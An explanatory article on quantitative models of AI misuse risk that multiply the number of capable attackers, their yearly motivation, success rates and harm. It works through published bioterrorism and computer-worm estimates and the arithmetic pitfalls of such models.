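# Modeling AI misuse as growth in the number of capable attackers

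## The idea of counting people who could carry out an attack

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to plan a terrorist attack or break into computer networks. Several AI companies test their systems for abilities that would help an attacker. In such a test, the share of novices who finish a dangerous task might rise by 10 percentage points when they have the system's help. But a company or government deciding on safeguards needs to know how much harm to expect each year once the system is in use. Estimating that from test results requires a model of who might attack. One simple kind of model multiplies the number of people who could carry out an attack by the fraction who would try, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attack does.

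In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research nonprofit GovAI, Righetti (2025) imagines a study finding that an AI system enables 10% more people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a dangerous virus, and asks how much more likely a major epidemic becomes. The study alone cannot answer this, because it measures what people can do in a laboratory, not how many people like them exist or how many would want to hurt anyone.

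*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest randomized trial so far of novices doing complex biological work in a real laboratory with help from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The trial ran for eight weeks with 153 novices. Those with LLMs did not succeed significantly more often than those with the internet alone, though they got further through the procedures. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A null result therefore applies only to the generation of models tested. Other tests cover only part of the work. The novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) answered written questions or wrote code, but did no laboratory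 work.

These tests try to measure misuse uplift, the increase in someone's ability to cause deliberate harm that comes from using an AI system, compared with the tools they already had. An actor is a person, group or state that the model treats as one potential attacker. The capability threshold is the level of skill and resources above which an actor could carry out a given attack. In AI companies' safety frameworks, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, the same term means a level of AI system performance that triggers safeguards, but here it always refers to the attacker. In the simplest model, uplift adds to the count of capable attackers only when it moves someone over the threshold, so a person far below it can learn a great deal from a chatbot without changing the count.

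### The basic product

In its simplest form the model is one multiplication:

**expected annual harm = people × share capable × share who try × success per attempt × harm per success**

Suppose that in a country of one million adults, one in a thousand has the skill and means to carry out an attack that would kill 100 people if it succeeded. If one in a thousand of those 1,000 capable people tries in a given year, there is one capable attacker that year. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the expected harm, meaning the long-run average, is 1 × 1/10 × 100, or 10 deaths a year. An attack would kill 100 people about once a decade, with no deaths in most years.

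If an AI system then doubles the share of capable people, there are 2,000 of them, two try each year, and the expected annual harm rises to 20 deaths. The original 10 deaths are the baseline risk, meaning the expected annual harm without the AI capability. The added 10 are the marginal risk.

Each share in the formula is a share of the people who remain after the previous step, so the multiplication is hard to dispute. The disputes are about the numbers, especially rates measured in one group and applied to another. The figure of 20 deaths depends on the assumption that the 1,000 newly capable people are as likely to attack, and to succeed, as the first 1,000. If they tried half as often, the marginal risk would be 5 deaths a year.

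The example has a thousand capable people and one capable attacker, and confusing the two is the easiest mistake to make with this kind of model. Capable people are all those above the threshold, whatever their intentions, and capable attackers are those among them who also try to carry out an attack. The example's rate of one in a thousand was invented to keep the arithmetic simple. It is far higher than Righetti's own estimates, which all put the share of capable people who would try in a given year below one in a million. At such rates, an AI system could give 100,000 more people the ability to mount an attack and add less than one attacker per decade. Whether that is reassuring depends on the last factor, since one successful attack in an epidemic scenario could kill millions.

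This also means that uplift can raise the risk without making anyone more malicious. Some people already want to attack but lack the skill, so the baseline count of capable attackers leaves them out. AI can add them to the count by giving them that skill.

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, define marginal risk as the difference from a baseline and absolute risk as the total. They list several baselines a developer could choose, including the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without any use of LLMs as its baseline. The choice can change whether a risk looks acceptable. Suppose that in the invented country five AI systems appear in turn and each adds two deaths a year.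 The increase is two deaths a year when the fifth system is measured against its predecessor, but ten when all five are measured against a world without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, in which each model looks acceptable but the accumulated risk does not.

Marginal risk should also be expressed as an amount of harm rather than a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The doubling in the example adds ten deaths a year, but doubling a baseline of one death per century would add only one death per century.

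### Four places where AI can act

So far this section has considered only how AI changes the number of capable people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization SaferAI, divides the risk of a cyberattack into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. AI can raise any of the four.

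In the invented country, every attacker makes one attempt a year. If AI doubles that, the expected harm rises from 10 deaths to 20, just as it did when the number of capable people doubled. Doubling the success rate or the harm per success has the same effect. Because the factors multiply, doubling two of them gives 40 deaths and doubling all four gives 160. Doubling the number of capable people, their attempts or their success rate makes disasters more frequent, while doubling the harm per success makes each disaster larger. Expected harm doesn't reflect this difference, but a society might reasonably prepare for the two cases in different ways.

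Even if doubling any factor has the same effect, the number of attackers deserves special attention, mainly because the least skilled groups are by far the largest. Righetti estimates that people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree outnumber those with a doctorate in laboratory biology by roughly a hundred to one. Suppose 500 of 1,000 experts and 100 of 100,000 graduates are capable of an attack. If AI raises the capable share of each group by five percentage points, it adds 50 capable experts and 5,000 capable graduates, and the total rises from 600 to 5,650. Making every expert capable would add only 500 people.

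The number of capable people can also grow by a larger factor than the success rate can. A success rate of one in ten can rise tenfold at most, because no probability exceeds one, but where almost nobody starts out capable, the number of capable people can grow a hundredfold or more. This wide range also makes the number hard to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor in one attack scenario, the answers varied much more for quantities such as the number of actors than for probabilities.

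None of this proves that new attackers are the main danger. The five percentage points were an assumption, and if AI gives graduates no real gain, it adds no capable attackers even among a hundred thousand of them. The cyber evidence also points against a simple rule. In Murray and colleagues' models of nine attack scenarios, no single factor was the main driver of the increase, and AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than skilled ones. Those results are estimates, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Still, the results make sense for a field like cybercrime, which already has many working attackers, so a better success rate or a few more attempts per attacker can add up to many more successful attacks. The number of capable attackers matters most for attacks that hardly anyone can carry out today. Righetti gives a similar reason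 for studying lone attackers and very small groups, because they are among the least able to succeed now, which leaves AI more room to make a difference.

### Spreading abilities and raising the ceiling

AI can help novices cross the threshold to an ability that other people already have, but it might also give the most skilled people an ability that is new to everyone. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) links each of these effects in biology to a type of AI. LLMs explain existing knowledge and help with problems, so they mainly make existing abilities accessible to more people. Biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to help design proteins and other biological agents, mainly increase the greatest harm that the most capable actors could do.

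Sandbrink sets out the combinations of LLMs and design tools in a two-by-two table. With neither, only a small number of actors can cause large-scale harm. LLMs alone bring today's abilities to more people. Design tools alone increase what capable people can do, but the number of those people stays small. With both, many people gain the increased abilities. In the product, LLMs raise the share of people who are capable and design tools raise the harm per success, so having both multiplies the two increases. This could happen if, for example, an LLM let an untrained person operate a design tool in plain language.

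The match between software and effect is loose, as Sandbrink acknowledges. Design tools could also lower barriers if their designs come to work without laboratory testing, and LLMs can also help trained people. One of Sandbrink's historical cases is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to produce biological weapons even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink suggests that an AI assistant might have helped with some of the steps that went wrong. For a modeler, this means that the capable share is well below one even in a highly trained group, and that AI can raise it.

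Righetti mainly counts the spread of known skills, and so describes the result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems at a given level. An estimate of this kind can have the correct number of capable attackers and still leave out the risk from weapons that no one could previously have made.

### The same arithmetic before AI

Writers were multiplying holders of a destructive technology by the chance that each would use it before anyone applied the method to chatbots. The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to know how long a civilization lasts once many of its members have the means to end it. The model has two parameters. *E* is the number of entities, whether individuals or states, that hold such a means. *P* is the probability that any one of them uses it in a given year. A single holder refrains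 for a year with probability 1 − *P*, so if all *E* holders act independently, the chance that civilization is still there after *y* years is

**C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)**

Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time, which for small *P* is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. Because only the product of the two parameters matters, if the number of holders grows a hundredfold, the yearly chance per holder has to fall a hundredfold to keep the median the same.

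Sotos put *E* at about 2 currently, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, and argued that biotechnology could raise it quickly. To gauge roughly how many people might have the relevant skills, Sotos searched a medical database and found about 1.6 million names on scientific articles about genetic techniques over eight years, with some 180,000 of them on five or more articles. If there are 10,000 holders of the technology and each has a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, the median survival time is about 700 years, with a 1% chance of the end coming in the first ten. For a million holders to give the same odds of survival, each one's yearly chance would have to be one in a billion, and Sotos doubted that human nature allows a lower figure.

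This model is the basic product with its last two factors fixed, so that every attempt succeeds and the first success ends everything. *E* corresponds to the number of capable people and *P* to the share who try. The baseline model holds both constant and gives every holder the same *P*. Sotos's own discussion shows that the assumption of a uniform *P* is the weak one. Someone might acquire the technology in order to use it, which makes their *P* 1, and one such holder would bring the end at once even if the other 9,999 were harmless. The same problem applies to AI, because people who ask a system for help with an attack are not a random sample of those it could help. A rate of attack taken from people who gained their skills for ordinary reasons may be too low for the people who ask.

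In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) raises a similar concern without an equation. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world gains far stronger powers of prevention and global governance. Bostrom's best-known illustration is "easy nukes," an imagined history in which anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do so, but human motives vary widely, and Bostrom thinks a small group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would act to destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves. The danger comes from the members of this group whom the technology has made capable of doing it.

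Bostrom sets no fixed number of holders. In the easy-nukes case almost everyone is one, and in other cases a technology starts with a few specialists and spreads as it gets easier to use. He finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. This figure can't be substituted for Sotos's *P*, because it is a share of the population at any time, while *P* is a chance per holder per year.

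The two also help show where simple multiplication stops working. In the basic product, halving the share who try halves the expected harm. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%, because devastation takes a threshold number of attackers. If a few hundred are enough, going from 8,000 to 4,000 doesn't prevent it. Bostrom is very unsure where the threshold lies, and spreads the probability about evenly across several orders of magnitude. A halving covers about 0.3 of one order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range three orders wide and 5% of a range six orders wide.

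The astronomer Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, nevertheless proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalization. The effect of deradicalization would depend on which side of the threshold the world is on. Halving the number of people willing to attack would save an average of five lives a year in the invented country, which has one attacker a year, but would probably come far too late in a world of easy nukes.

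## Choosing the factors to multiply

A modeler who uses the basic product must decide where one factor ends and the next begins. Two models can divide the same skills and motives differently and reach the same total, but they will need different evidence and be prone to different errors. GovAI published two of the three structures below, one for biology and one for computer worms. The third is from SaferAI, which has applied it to cyberattacks.

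### Three published structures

Righetti multiplies six factors:

**actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalization rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths**

Actors are people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory with nobody interfering. Operational success is the share of those who could also do it in the real world, working in secret and avoiding the police. Multiplying these three gives the number of capable people. The radicalization rate, called the motivation rate here, is the share of capable people who put at least a month of effort into such an attack in a given year. The last two factors are the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people and the expected number of deaths if it does.

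Righetti considers only individuals and groups of up to five who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organization, and only weapons that spread from person to person. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Righetti divides potential attackers into three skill groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else with the necessary money. Righetti chose education because both the debate about expertise and the available statistics use it, but notes that a split by wealth or personal initiative could also be useful.

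Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, use only three factors for each class of attacker:

**capability × willingness × damages**

A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti study only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017, and they count only economic damage. Their five classes of actor are hobbyist hackers, individual professionals, organized groups such as criminal gangs, states with strong cyber programs, and the handful of most capable states. Capability is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch such a worm in the next year. Willingness is the probability that at least one member of the class would launch one if able. Because capability describes a single actor and willingness describes a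 whole class, Halstead and Righetti multiply them by assuming that all actors in a class are equally capable, so either every member could launch a worm or none could.

SaferAI's four factors come from a standard risk management formula that multiplies how often someone starts an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the harm it causes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* splits the first term into the number of actors and the attempts per actor, because AI could draw in more attackers and let each one work faster. Each scenario that Murray and colleagues model combines an attacker, a target and a method, and the scenarios range from hobbyists sending fraudulent emails to espionage by leading states. The number of actors in a scenario covers only those who carry out that kind of attack, so the model includes neither the number of capable people nor a motivation rate.

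| | Righetti | Halstead and Righetti | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Epidemic started by one to five people | Worm that damages data | Nine types of cyberattack |
| Who could attack | People × laboratory success × operational success | Capability of the class | No separate factor |
| Who tries | Share of capable people per year | Chance that at least one class member is willing | Actors × attempts per actor per year |
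| Success of an attempt | Chance of an epidemic | Part of capability | Product of the steps in the attack |
| Harm | Deaths per epidemic | Economic damage of the first major attack | Economic damage per success |

Leaving out the motivation rate means the modeler doesn't have to estimate a number on which there is very little evidence. This works for crimes like ransomware, where investigators can at least look for active groups and count them. But when the number of actors rises, the model can't show whether AI has given more people the skill to attack or given more skilled people a reason to attack. The approach also fails for attacks that nobody carries out yet, such as Murray and colleagues' example of unskilled hackers targeting a nuclear facility. The baseline number of actors is zero, so multiplying it by any growth factor still gives zero. A model that starts with the number of capable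 people can still produce a useful estimate, because it multiplies a large population by a very small rate.

### The number of attacks and the chance of at least one

Multiplying capable people by a yearly motivation rate gives the expected number of attacks in a year, often written λ (lambda). A decision-maker may instead want to know the probability of at least one attack. If *n* capable people each have the same small, independent chance *p* of attacking, Sotos's survival formula gives (1 − *p*)^*n* as the chance that nobody attacks in a year. This is very close to e^(−*np*), and since *np* is the expected number of attacks,

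**P(at least one attack) = 1 − e^(−λ)**

When λ is 0.01, the formula gives 0.995%, so the expected number and the probability are almost the same. The formula gives 9.5% when λ is 0.1, 63% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. As the expected number grows without limit, the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it.

The choice between the chance of at least one successful attack in a year and the expected number of successes depends on how common the attack is. Righetti's central estimates for an epidemic are around 1% a year or less, so the choice hardly matters there. For fraudulent emails, the chance of at least one success in a year is practically 100% with or without AI, so only the count can show a change. Murray and colleagues accordingly report expected yearly losses. Large worms fall in between, where the two measures can differ a lot.

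Halstead and Righetti use the at-least-one form to combine their five classes. They multiply capability by willingness to get the probability *p*ᵢ that class *i* attacks in a given year, and then calculate

**P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)**

Suppose only two classes of attackers matter, with a 20% and a 30% chance of attacking in a given year. Neither attacks in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of years, so the chance of at least one attack is 44%. Adding the two probabilities gives 50%, because it counts twice the 6% of years in which both classes attack. However, 0.5 is the correct expected number of attacks per year, and can be multiplied by the damage per attack if each attack causes separate harm.

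Halstead and Righetti multiply the probability by the damage of one attack because they model only the first major worm. They found it too hard to model whether that attack would frighten companies into better security or inspire imitators. They add that harm before society has reacted is especially relevant because AI companies' safety policies are meant to prevent sudden disasters. This is a reasonable way to limit the problem, but the result excludes damage from later worms, so it isn't comparable to an estimate of total yearly damage.

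Multiplying the chances that each class does nothing also assumes that the classes act independently, which the history of worms gives some reason to doubt. In April 2017 a group leaked several powerful exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to states in two different classes. Events like this make attacks cluster, so that more years have no attacks and more have several. If the 20% class in the example attacked only in years when the 30% class did too, the chance of at least one attack would be 30% instead of 44%, while the expected number would stay at 0.5. The public release of a capable AI system could make attacks cluster in the same way.

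### Why the number of actors should be explicit

The main scenario in the worm model is a study finding that AI enables 25% of individual professional hackers to develop the kind of exploit such a worm needs, given three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti put the number of these hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so the scenario would make between 2,500 and 25,000 of them capable. Suppose each capable hacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a worm in a given year. The results for the two ends of the range are:

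- With 2,500 capable hackers, the expected number of attacks is 0.25 and the chance of at least one is about 22%.
- With 25,000, the expected number is 2.5 and the chance of at least one is about 92%.

The hackers' motives are the same in both cases. But a model with a single willingness factor has no separate input for the number of hackers, so anyone estimating willingness has to guess how many there are and how likely each one is to act, then combine the two guesses mentally. Two experts could agree about motives and still give very different answers because they pictured classes of different sizes, and this would appear in the survey results as a disagreement about willingness. Halstead and Righetti concede in a footnote that willingness probably increases with the number of actors in a class, and that a separate factor for that number might have been preferable.

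Assuming that a whole class is equally capable also distorts the estimate. If all the hackers were capable, the chance that at least one would act is 63% for a class of 10,000 and almost 100% for a class of 100,000. A modeler who entered the 25% from the study as the capability factor would multiply these by 0.25 and get 16% and 25%. The direct count gave 22% and 92%. Even if most of a class is not capable, the few who are may be enough for an attack. Multiplying this way can never give more than 25%, because it treats the study's result as a 25% chance that every hacker is capable, when the study found that a quarter of them are.

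The difference is even larger in money. If each worm did $10 billion of damage, an increase from 2,500 to 25,000 capable hackers would raise the expected damage from the first attack each year about fourfold, from $2.2 billion to $9.2 billion. If every attack were counted at full damage, expected annual damage would rise tenfold, from $2.5 billion to $25 billion.

An explicit count matters much less for the smallest classes. Halstead and Righetti put about five states in their top class, few enough for an expert to think about each in turn.

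### Years, people and groups

The number of capable people is a stock, a quantity that exists at a given moment, like the population of a city. Attempts are a flow, counted per year. Multiplying the number of capable people by the motivation rate, in attempts per capable person per year, gives the number of attempts per year. Writing the units next to each factor is an easy way to catch mistakes.

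One such mistake is to mix periods of different lengths. Halstead and Righetti first asked their survey respondents about capability and willingness over three months, then over twelve months in a second round, to match the annual risk they wanted to estimate. If quarters are independent, a 10% chance of attack in each one gives a 34% chance of at least one attack over a year.

Righetti's model counts a person as trying in any year in which they put in at least a month of effort, so someone who works on an attack for two years could be counted twice. But the laboratory success rate already averages over how long people persist before giving up, and Righetti considers periods of up to two years. Counting the person in both years would give a single project two full chances of success, so it is safer to count each attempt only in the year it begins.

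The estimate also depends on whether an attacker is a person or a group. Righetti counts individuals but allows them to work in groups of up to five. A plot by five people correctly counts once if the motivation rate is calculated by dividing past plots by the number of people who could have joined one, but it might count as five attacks if the rate comes from a survey of how many people are willing. Counting individuals can also make the estimate too low, because five people who each lack a different skill might be capable together, but none of them would be counted as capable.

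Attackers are harder to count when they are states or criminals. Halstead and Righetti treat each state as one actor, however many hacking teams it employs. This works for estimating willingness, since releasing a destructive worm would presumably be a national decision, but it would work poorly for counting thousands of routine break-ins. Criminals often divide an attack among themselves. In one scenario that Murray and colleagues model, a broker steals passwords and sells them to other criminals, and much of the harm comes when a buyer uses them for ransomware. Counting the broker and the buyer as separate attackers, each responsible for the full damage, would count the same loss twice. Murray and colleagues suggest linking the model of the password theft to the model of the ransomware attack.

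An attempt can mean a single fraudulent email or a whole campaign, which may reach thousands of targets. If one in 1,000 emails succeeds, two campaigns of 1,000 emails each produce two successes on average. A modeler who multiplied that rate by the number of campaigns instead of the number of emails would expect 0.002. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by building the scenario around attacks on single targets.

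### Making each factor conditional on the one before

As in the basic product, each factor has to describe only what remains after the previous step. For the technical and operational parts of an attack, the rule is

**P(both) = P(technical success) × P(operational success, given technical success)**

Modelers break this rule easily because the data for the second factor usually come from the general population. Suppose that in a group of 10,000 people, 1,000 could manage the technical part and 2,000 could manage the operational part. Multiplying 10% by 20% gives 2%, or 200 people who could do both. But someone who has mastered a hard technical task is probably more careful and persistent than average, so perhaps 500 of the 1,000 could also manage the operational part. The simple product is then too low by a factor of 2.5, because multiplying the two percentages excludes careless and impatient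 people twice, once for each part.

Reviewers of an early draft raised this problem with Righetti, who responded by raising the probability of operational success. It might be about 20% for novices in general, but Righetti uses 50% for novices who have already succeeded in the laboratory. The size of the correction depends on why people succeed at the first stage. If they succeed mainly by luck, their success is weak evidence of other abilities, and 20% would be about right for them too.

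However, Righetti's published figures for this factor are inconsistent. The adjusted rate for the two less educated groups is 50% in the text, 26% in the table of estimates and 33% in the summary table, where it is labeled as the share who would be caught or stopped. Anyone who reuses the model has to choose one, and using 50% instead of 26% nearly doubles the number of capable people in those groups.

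The same error can occur inside a single factor. As a rough check on laboratory success, Righetti takes a procedure with 14 difficult steps and assumes a 3% chance of a mistake at each, a rate taken from surgery. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.97 to the 14th power, or about 65%. Righetti points out that this estimate is biased downward, because a surgeon who has done ten operations without a mistake is probably better than average and so more likely to succeed at the eleventh.

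Murray and colleagues apply the rule in SaferAI's models through the questions they ask experts. They divide an attack into as many as 14 steps and ask how likely each step is to succeed if the one before it succeeded. They also look for failures that would be counted twice. An attacker who fails at the preparations never launches an attack, which already lowers the number of attempts per year, so in some scenarios they set the probability of success for preparatory steps to 100%. They still let the quality of the preparation affect the chances of the later steps.

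The risk estimate will be too low if a model counts a lack of skill twice, and too high if it counts the effect of AI twice. Suppose a trial finds that people with an AI system complete a difficult task twice as often as people without one. A modeler might double both the share of people who are capable and the success per attempt, since both seem to depend on that task. The expected harm would then rise fourfold, although the trial measured only one doubling. The modeler should apply the trial's result only to the factor that describes the task, and should change the other factor only if there is separate evidence for it.

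Modelers also have to re-estimate conditional factors for the world with AI. The adjustment from 20% to 50% makes sense because few novices succeed in the laboratory today, and those who do are exceptional. If AI helped many more novices succeed there, the successful group would be less exceptional, and its operational success rate might fall back toward 20%. AI help with the operational part would raise the rate again. Righetti's summary table uses the same operational rates with and without AI, even though the scenario includes help with both parts. The two effects might cancel out, but only by coincidence, so a modeler should estimate them separately.

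In all three structures, some factors still depend on each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that SaferAI's method does not connect the number of actors to the chance of success, although more people would presumably try an attack that had become easier. If AI doubled the success rate and this attracted 50% more attackers, the expected harm would triple, but a model that did not connect the two factors would show it only doubling.

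### How finely to divide

A modeler can divide either the population or the attack. Dividing the population matters when skill and motivation are correlated. In the earlier example, 500 of 1,000 experts and 100 of 100,000 graduates are capable. Suppose 3 in 10,000 experts would try in a given year and graduates are a tenth as likely to try, the ratio Righetti uses between people with biology doctorates and those with bachelor's degrees. The experts then contribute 0.15 attacks a year and the graduates 0.003, for a total of 0.153.

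A modeler who put everyone into a single group would count 600 capable people with an average motivation rate of about 3.3 in 100,000, and would predict 0.02 attacks a year, about an eighth of the correct figure. The estimate is too low because the average rate comes almost entirely from graduates, while most of the capable people are experts. Using two groups fixes this, and more groups help only if their rates differ and someone can estimate them.

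Dividing the attack into more steps has clearer drawbacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists several benefits of small steps: they are easier to think about, show which obstacle matters most, and can be matched to specific tests of AI systems. But an expert who judges a whole attack can draw on knowledge of how such attacks usually turn out, including those that follow routes missing from any diagram. When experts estimate many small steps, each expert may imagine a different attack, and the product of their estimates may not describe any of them. To limit this problem, SaferAI's method uses the same expert's estimates for all the factors in each simulated calculation.

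Each added factor also means more work for the experts who make the estimates. Murray and colleagues gave human experts one scenario, with ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, with an uncertainty range and reasons for each. The experts then repeated the whole exercise after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models instead of human experts.

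Halstead and Righetti prefer simple models partly because adding factors creates more chances for correlated errors and more small choices through which a modeler can influence the result unnoticed. Whether to divide the estimate into factors at all is a separate dispute, and they also asked their respondents to estimate the overall risk directly. But their willingness factor shows that a model can also be too simple. Estimating the number of hackers requires different evidence from estimating each hacker's motives, and AI could change how many hackers are capable without changing what any of them wants.

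That suggests adding a factor only if it has its own evidence or if AI affects it differently from neighboring factors. Righetti's separation of laboratory and operational success meets both conditions. Laboratory trials measure only laboratory success, and an AI system might help with one and refuse to help with the other.

Access, the chance that an attacker can get an AI system to help despite its safeguards, also passes, though none of the three structures includes it in its basic product. Murray and colleagues left it out because determined attackers could get around the safeguards of the time, but they expect it to become more important as safeguards improve. It should multiply only the harm that AI adds, because an attacker whom the system refuses can still use older tools. In the invented country, where AI raised the expected deaths from 10 to 20 a year, safeguards that stopped half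 of all attackers from getting help would bring the total down to 15. Applying the factor to the whole product would give 10, which would wrongly imply that the safeguards had removed all the risk AI added.

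## Estimating the size of each skill group

Righetti estimates the size of each skill group by scaling American degree statistics up to the world, because no government keeps a list of people who could make a dangerous virus. These totals include everyone in each group, before any estimate of what share is capable.

### From one graduating class to the world

For each group, Righetti multiplies four numbers:

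**people per US cohort × effective cohorts × share with enough money × world multiplier**

A cohort is everyone who earns the degree in one year. For bachelor's degrees in science or engineering the product is 435,000 × 25 × 0.6 × 3.5, or about 23 million, which Righetti rounds to 20 million. The figures for all three groups, with 90% intervals in brackets, are:

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's in science or engineering | Everyone else |
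|---|---|---|---|
| People per US cohort | 2,600 (1,000–5,000) | 435,000 (350,000–500,000) | 4 million (3–5 million) |
| Effective cohorts | 16 (8–25) | 25 (20–30) | 40 (30–45) |
| Share with enough money | 0.6 (0.2–0.85) | 0.6 (0.2–0.85) | 0.3 (0.1–0.7) |
| World multiplier | 3.5 (3–5) | 3.5 (3–5) | 4 (3–6) |
| Rounded product | 100,000 (20,000–200,000) | 20 million (5–50 million) | 200 million (50–500 million) |
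| Final estimate | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |

The cohort sizes are the only line that rests mainly on direct data, but they still depend on which doctorates are counted, since many biologists work with data and never touch a laboratory bench. Righetti gets 2,600 a year from the subject categories in the 2022 US survey of doctorates and 3,600 from those in the 2019 survey, out of roughly 10,000 biology doctorates in each case. Allowing for foreign students who later leave the country makes much less difference, lowering the doctorate count by 8% at most.

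People aged 20 to 64 make up 45 cohorts, but the older ones are smaller. In the late 1970s American universities produced only 35–40% as many of these graduates as they do now, which means that cohorts shrink by a little over 2% for each year one goes back. If each cohort is 97.7% as large as the next, all 45 together equal

**1 + 0.977 + 0.977² + … + 0.977⁴⁴ ≈ 28**

cohorts of today's size. Righetti then takes off something for skills that people have forgotten or that have gone out of date, which leaves 25 cohorts for bachelor's degrees and 16 for doctorates. The discount for doctorates is close to a guess, at anywhere from 0.5% to 5% a year. The experts Righetti consulted didn't know how to set it, and an older scientist might relearn a technique quickly.

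The third line removes people who couldn't pay for the equipment, which experts price at between $10,000 and $100,000. Righetti judges from surveys of household wealth and income that about 75% of Americans could afford $10,000 and 50% could afford $100,000, and settles on 60%. Graduates are richer than average, which would raise the share to 70%, but recent graduates and known terrorists are both younger than average, which would lower it to 45%. A weighted average of the two gives 53%, close to the 60% in the table. For everyone else, an appendix gives 45%, but the table uses 30%. Using 45% would increase that group from about 190 million to 290 million.

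The correction for terrorists' ages also applies a fact about attackers to a count of the general population. Righetti points out that people selected for age and wealth may not be as likely to attack as the population they came from. A modeler who keeps the correction needs a motivation rate for that narrower group.

Population is a poor guide to the world multiplier because the United States has about one twenty-fifth of the world's people but a much larger share of its degrees and savings. Righetti compares several other ratios, including national income (just under 7), the number of people in the richest tenth of the world (about 4) and the number of universities (3 to 5). The biggest difference comes from how one treats China and India. The leading countries together produce 11 times as many science graduates as the United States does alone, but only 3.6 times as many without those two.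 Leaving them out assumes that none of their graduates could afford the equipment. If those graduates were a quarter as likely as Americans to have the money, the multiplier would be about 5.5 and the group would number 36 million, which is within the published interval but near the top.

### How wide the intervals should be

Multiplying the low ends of all four lines gives about 4 million science graduates, and multiplying the high ends gives 64 million. That range is too wide, because four separate estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. Let *w* be the top of an interval divided by its bottom. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal (meaning that being too high by a factor of two is as likely as being too low by a factor of two), the width *W* of the product follows from

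**(ln W)² = (ln w₁)² + (ln w₂)² + (ln w₃)² + (ln w₄)²**

For science graduates, the four widths are about 1.4, 1.5, 4.3 and 1.7, so *W* is about 5 and the interval runs from 10 million to 50 million. This is close to the final estimate in the table. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about the share with enough money. Without that uncertainty, *W* would be only about 2. For doctorates, the cohort size contributes most because it is unclear which fields to include.

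Righetti raised the number of doctorates from 100,000 to 150,000 after comparing the result with private estimates. The published report omits this comparison, which may be available on request. Some public evidence also supports the order of magnitude. Sotos searched medical articles, a method that doesn't rely on degrees or wealth, and found about 180,000 names that each appeared on five or more papers about genetic techniques.

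Anyone reusing these numbers should take them from the table, not the accompanying text. The text puts the ratio of science graduates to doctorates at only ten to one among people with at least $10,000, while the table, which already counts only people with that much money, implies more than a hundred to one.

### Counting hackers by the operations they can mount

Degrees are less useful for counting hackers, so Halstead and Righetti classify attackers by their resources. They use five levels of operational capacity from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND on how to protect AI systems from theft. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also matches its security measures to five levels of attacker.

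| Level | Largest operation | Class of attacker | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | About 1 million |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Organized groups | 100–1,000 |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Strong cyber states | 10–50 |
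| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | Leading cyber states | About 5 |

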